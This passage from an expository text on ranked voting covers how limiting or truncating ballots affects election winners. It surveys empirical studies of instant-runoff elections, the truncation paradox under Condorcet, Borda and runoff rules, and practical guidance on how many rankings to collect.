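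Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, shortened the ballots of 1,171 elections and applied instant runoff at each length. They included only elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority and voters could rank every candidate.

| Names counted | Elections where the limit could matter | Same winner as with full ballots |
|---|---|---|
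| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

These figures probably overstate the effect for ordinary elections. They exclude elections won by a first-round majority, where ballot length cannot matter, and 1,037 of the remaining elections filled several seats on Scottish councils, where the leading candidates tend to be close. In only three of the 132 single-seat elections, some ballot length above one would have changed the winner.

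Tomlinson and colleagues had found that shorter ballots could change the winner in a quarter of 168 elections. Dickerson and colleagues' results largely agree. They found more than one winner across ballot lengths in about a quarter of their elections, mostly because the plurality winner differed from the winner at every longer length. The lower rows of the table are the relevant ones for choosing between three names and five.

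Letting voters rank more candidates does not always bring the result closer to that of full ballots. In the 2012 election for a ward in North Ayrshire, with 11 candidates, John Ferguson wins at every ballot length except nine, where Joe Cullinane wins. Dickerson and colleagues also found 21 elections in which the Condorcet winner wins at one length, loses at a longer one and wins again at one longer still. Overall, though, the Condorcet winner wins more often with longer ballots. Among elections in which the Condorcet winner won at some length, that candidate won 77% when ballots were limited to one name and 97% when they were limited to three.

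Simulations had suggested much larger effects. Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley (2020) simulated elections with four, five and six candidates. In their random model, according to Dickerson and colleagues, counting only the first two names on each ballot changed the winner in about 20%, 30% and 40% of cases, respectively. Real elections usually have a few front-runners, so most voters rank one of them near the top.

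All these studies assume that voters facing a limit would simply cut their lists short, but some would change which candidates they rank. A voter in Minneapolis, where the limit is three, may drop a favourite with no real chance of winning to make room for a stronger candidate. *Slate Size, Policy Caps, and Ballot Completion in Ranked-Choice Elections* (2026) uses ballot records from New York City's Democratic primaries and reports a clear kink in ballot completion at the limit of five candidates.

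When voters choose to rank only some of the candidates, a different candidate might have won if they had ranked more. According to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), the median share of ballots naming only one candidate is about a third in American ranked-choice elections with three or four candidates and no strong majority favourite. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) estimated how often completing exhausted ballots would change the result, and found a real chance of it only in highly competitive elections. In three of them, a different winner was almost certain when the model completed ballots by imitating similar ones, which suggests that some groups' ballots run out more often than others'. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, defends exhausted ballots in *What if Voters Don't Rank all the Candidates?* as equivalent to votes for minor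 candidates or to lower turnout in a separate runoff. Its comparison does not cover ballots cut short by a limit on how many candidates voters could rank.

*Proportionality in Practice* (2025) completed the ballots of 1,070 multi-seat Scottish elections by extending each short list the way voters with the same first choices had extended theirs. The proportionality results hardly changed, because even with complete ballots few groups of voters were large and united enough to be entitled to a seat.

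### Stopping early on purpose

A judge can also leave names off to influence the result. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn studied this in the early 1980s as *sincere truncation*. The truncation is sincere because the judge reports nothing false. The *truncation paradox* occurs under a rule if some judges can get a result they prefer by submitting only the top part of their true rankings.

Fishburn and Brams proved in 1984 that under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by listing fewer items. Suppose two judges rank *a b c*, five rank *b a c* and four rank *c a b*. Item *a* is the Condorcet winner, beating *b* by 6–5 and *c* by 7–4. If the five judges who prefer *b* list only *b*, they no longer count as preferring *a* to *c*, and *c* beats *a* by 4–2. The majorities now form a cycle in which *a* over *b* has the smallest margin, so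 the Kemeny rule returns *b c a* and *b* wins.

The result depends on how the votes are counted. Ranked pairs with winning votes would still put *a* first, because the 4–2 majority is then the weakest. If the rule treats unlisted items as missing, a list with one name orders no pairs, so the five judges' lists have no effect and the other six judges decide the result. Four of those six put *c* first.

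Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect*, calculated how often the paradox is possible under rules that award points by position. The calculation assumes three candidates, a very large electorate, and an equal chance of every distribution of votes over the six rankings.

| Rule | Unlisted items get last-place points | Mean of the open places | Best open place |
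|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 37.1% | 17.8% | 0% |
| One point for every place but the last | 75.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Borda, eliminating the lowest scorer | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Borda, eliminating everyone below average | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The zeros hold for any number of candidates. Suppose a judge prefers *y* to the current winner *x* and shortens the list. If *y* is still listed, its points stay the same, while *x*'s points stay the same or rise. If both drop off, they receive equal points, so *y* loses any lead it had over *x* on that ballot. Either way, *y* does not gain on *x*. The modified Borda count is equivalent, so it is immune too, as Kamwa notes in a later article, *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* (2022).

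Kamwa also exempts instant runoff, but the exemption holds only with three candidates. Suppose two voters rank *a b c d*, three rank *b c*, four rank *c d* and five list only *d*. Candidate *a* is eliminated first, and its votes transfer to *b*, which then has 5. Candidate *c* is eliminated next with 4 votes, and *d* beats *b* by 9–5. If the first two voters list only *a*, *b* is eliminated after *a*, and *c* beats *d* by 7–5. Those two voters prefer *c* to *d*, so they benefit from shortening their ballots.

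Plurality is the only common rule under which a judge loses nothing by listing only a favourite. Under instant runoff, extra names cannot hurt the favourite, because they are not counted until the favourite is eliminated, but a judge who lists one name may have no say in the last round. The pessimistic Borda count rewards judges for listing only one name. For committees, *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) finds that only two of the rules it studies are immune to both truncation and *burying*, which means ranking a rival lower than one really would, though none is immune to all strategic voting.

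### What the trick requires

Judges benefit from truncation only if they know roughly how the others will vote. In the example with eleven judges, the five who list only *b* risk electing *c*, their last choice. If six judges rather than four rank *c a b*, *a* still wins on full lists, by 8–5 over *b* and 7–6 over *c*. But when the five truncate their lists, *c* beats *a* 6–2, the weakest majority in the cycle becomes *b* over *c*, and the Kemeny rule puts *c* first.

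Gaining from shorter ballots also takes many voters. Kamwa's percentages cover situations in which a whole group with a common interest could gain by acting together. Fox and Bruyns looked for such cases in real ballots. In one election, Vance would have overtaken Flora if 186 of the 735 voters who ranked Vance, Flora and Bryant in that order had listed only Vance. In another, the strategy involved 1,589 voters with various favourites, who would have been hard to organise.

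A third obstacle is computational. Some rules are easy to manipulate when voters and candidates fall along a line, but Menon and Larson show in *Computational aspects of strategic behaviour in elections with top-truncated ballots* (2017) that allowing short ballots makes manipulating many of them NP-hard again. This offers limited protection, since NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of large problems, and a committee choosing among five applicants can try every option.

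These replies are convincing for a city election but much less so for a committee whose members have discussed the candidates for an hour. They also do not apply to the pessimistic Borda count, because a voter can see without any polling that listing only their favourite helps that candidate most.

### How many names to ask for

Three names per judge are usually enough to find the winner when hundreds of judges broadly agree or when there are only a few serious contenders. Small panels with divided opinions need longer lists. In simulations with 15 judges, seven alternatives and little agreement, even the harmonic rule needed four names to pick its full-ballot winner almost every time. For a panel like that, asking for complete lists is safer if there are few enough alternatives to rank.

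Most of these studies examine only the winner, but a consensus ranking also orders the other candidates. If ten judges each name three of fifty applicants, they can mention at most thirty, and at least twenty tie at the bottom under any rule. Organisers who will use the first ten places should ask for lists long enough that most plausible candidates for those places appear on several lists.

If judges cannot rank that many, the organiser can ask a different question. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2020) compares asking each voter for a top-ℓ list with asking each voter to rank ℓ candidates picked at random. Random subsets provide comparisons among weak candidates as well as strong ones, but candidates outside a voter's subset must be treated as missing. Meir Kalech and colleagues studied collecting one name from each judge, then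 a second, and stopping as soon as the winner is certain.

An organiser who already has lists of length k can cut them to k − 1 and k − 2 and recompute the result. If the winner changes, the lists may be too short or the contest too close to call. An unchanged winner is weaker evidence that the lists are long enough, because the winner can stay the same over several lengths and then change. In the 2021 by-election on the Isle of Bute, Kim Findlay wins with lists of one, two or three names, but Liz McCabe wins with four.

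As with position weights, the organiser should fix the length before anyone submits a list.
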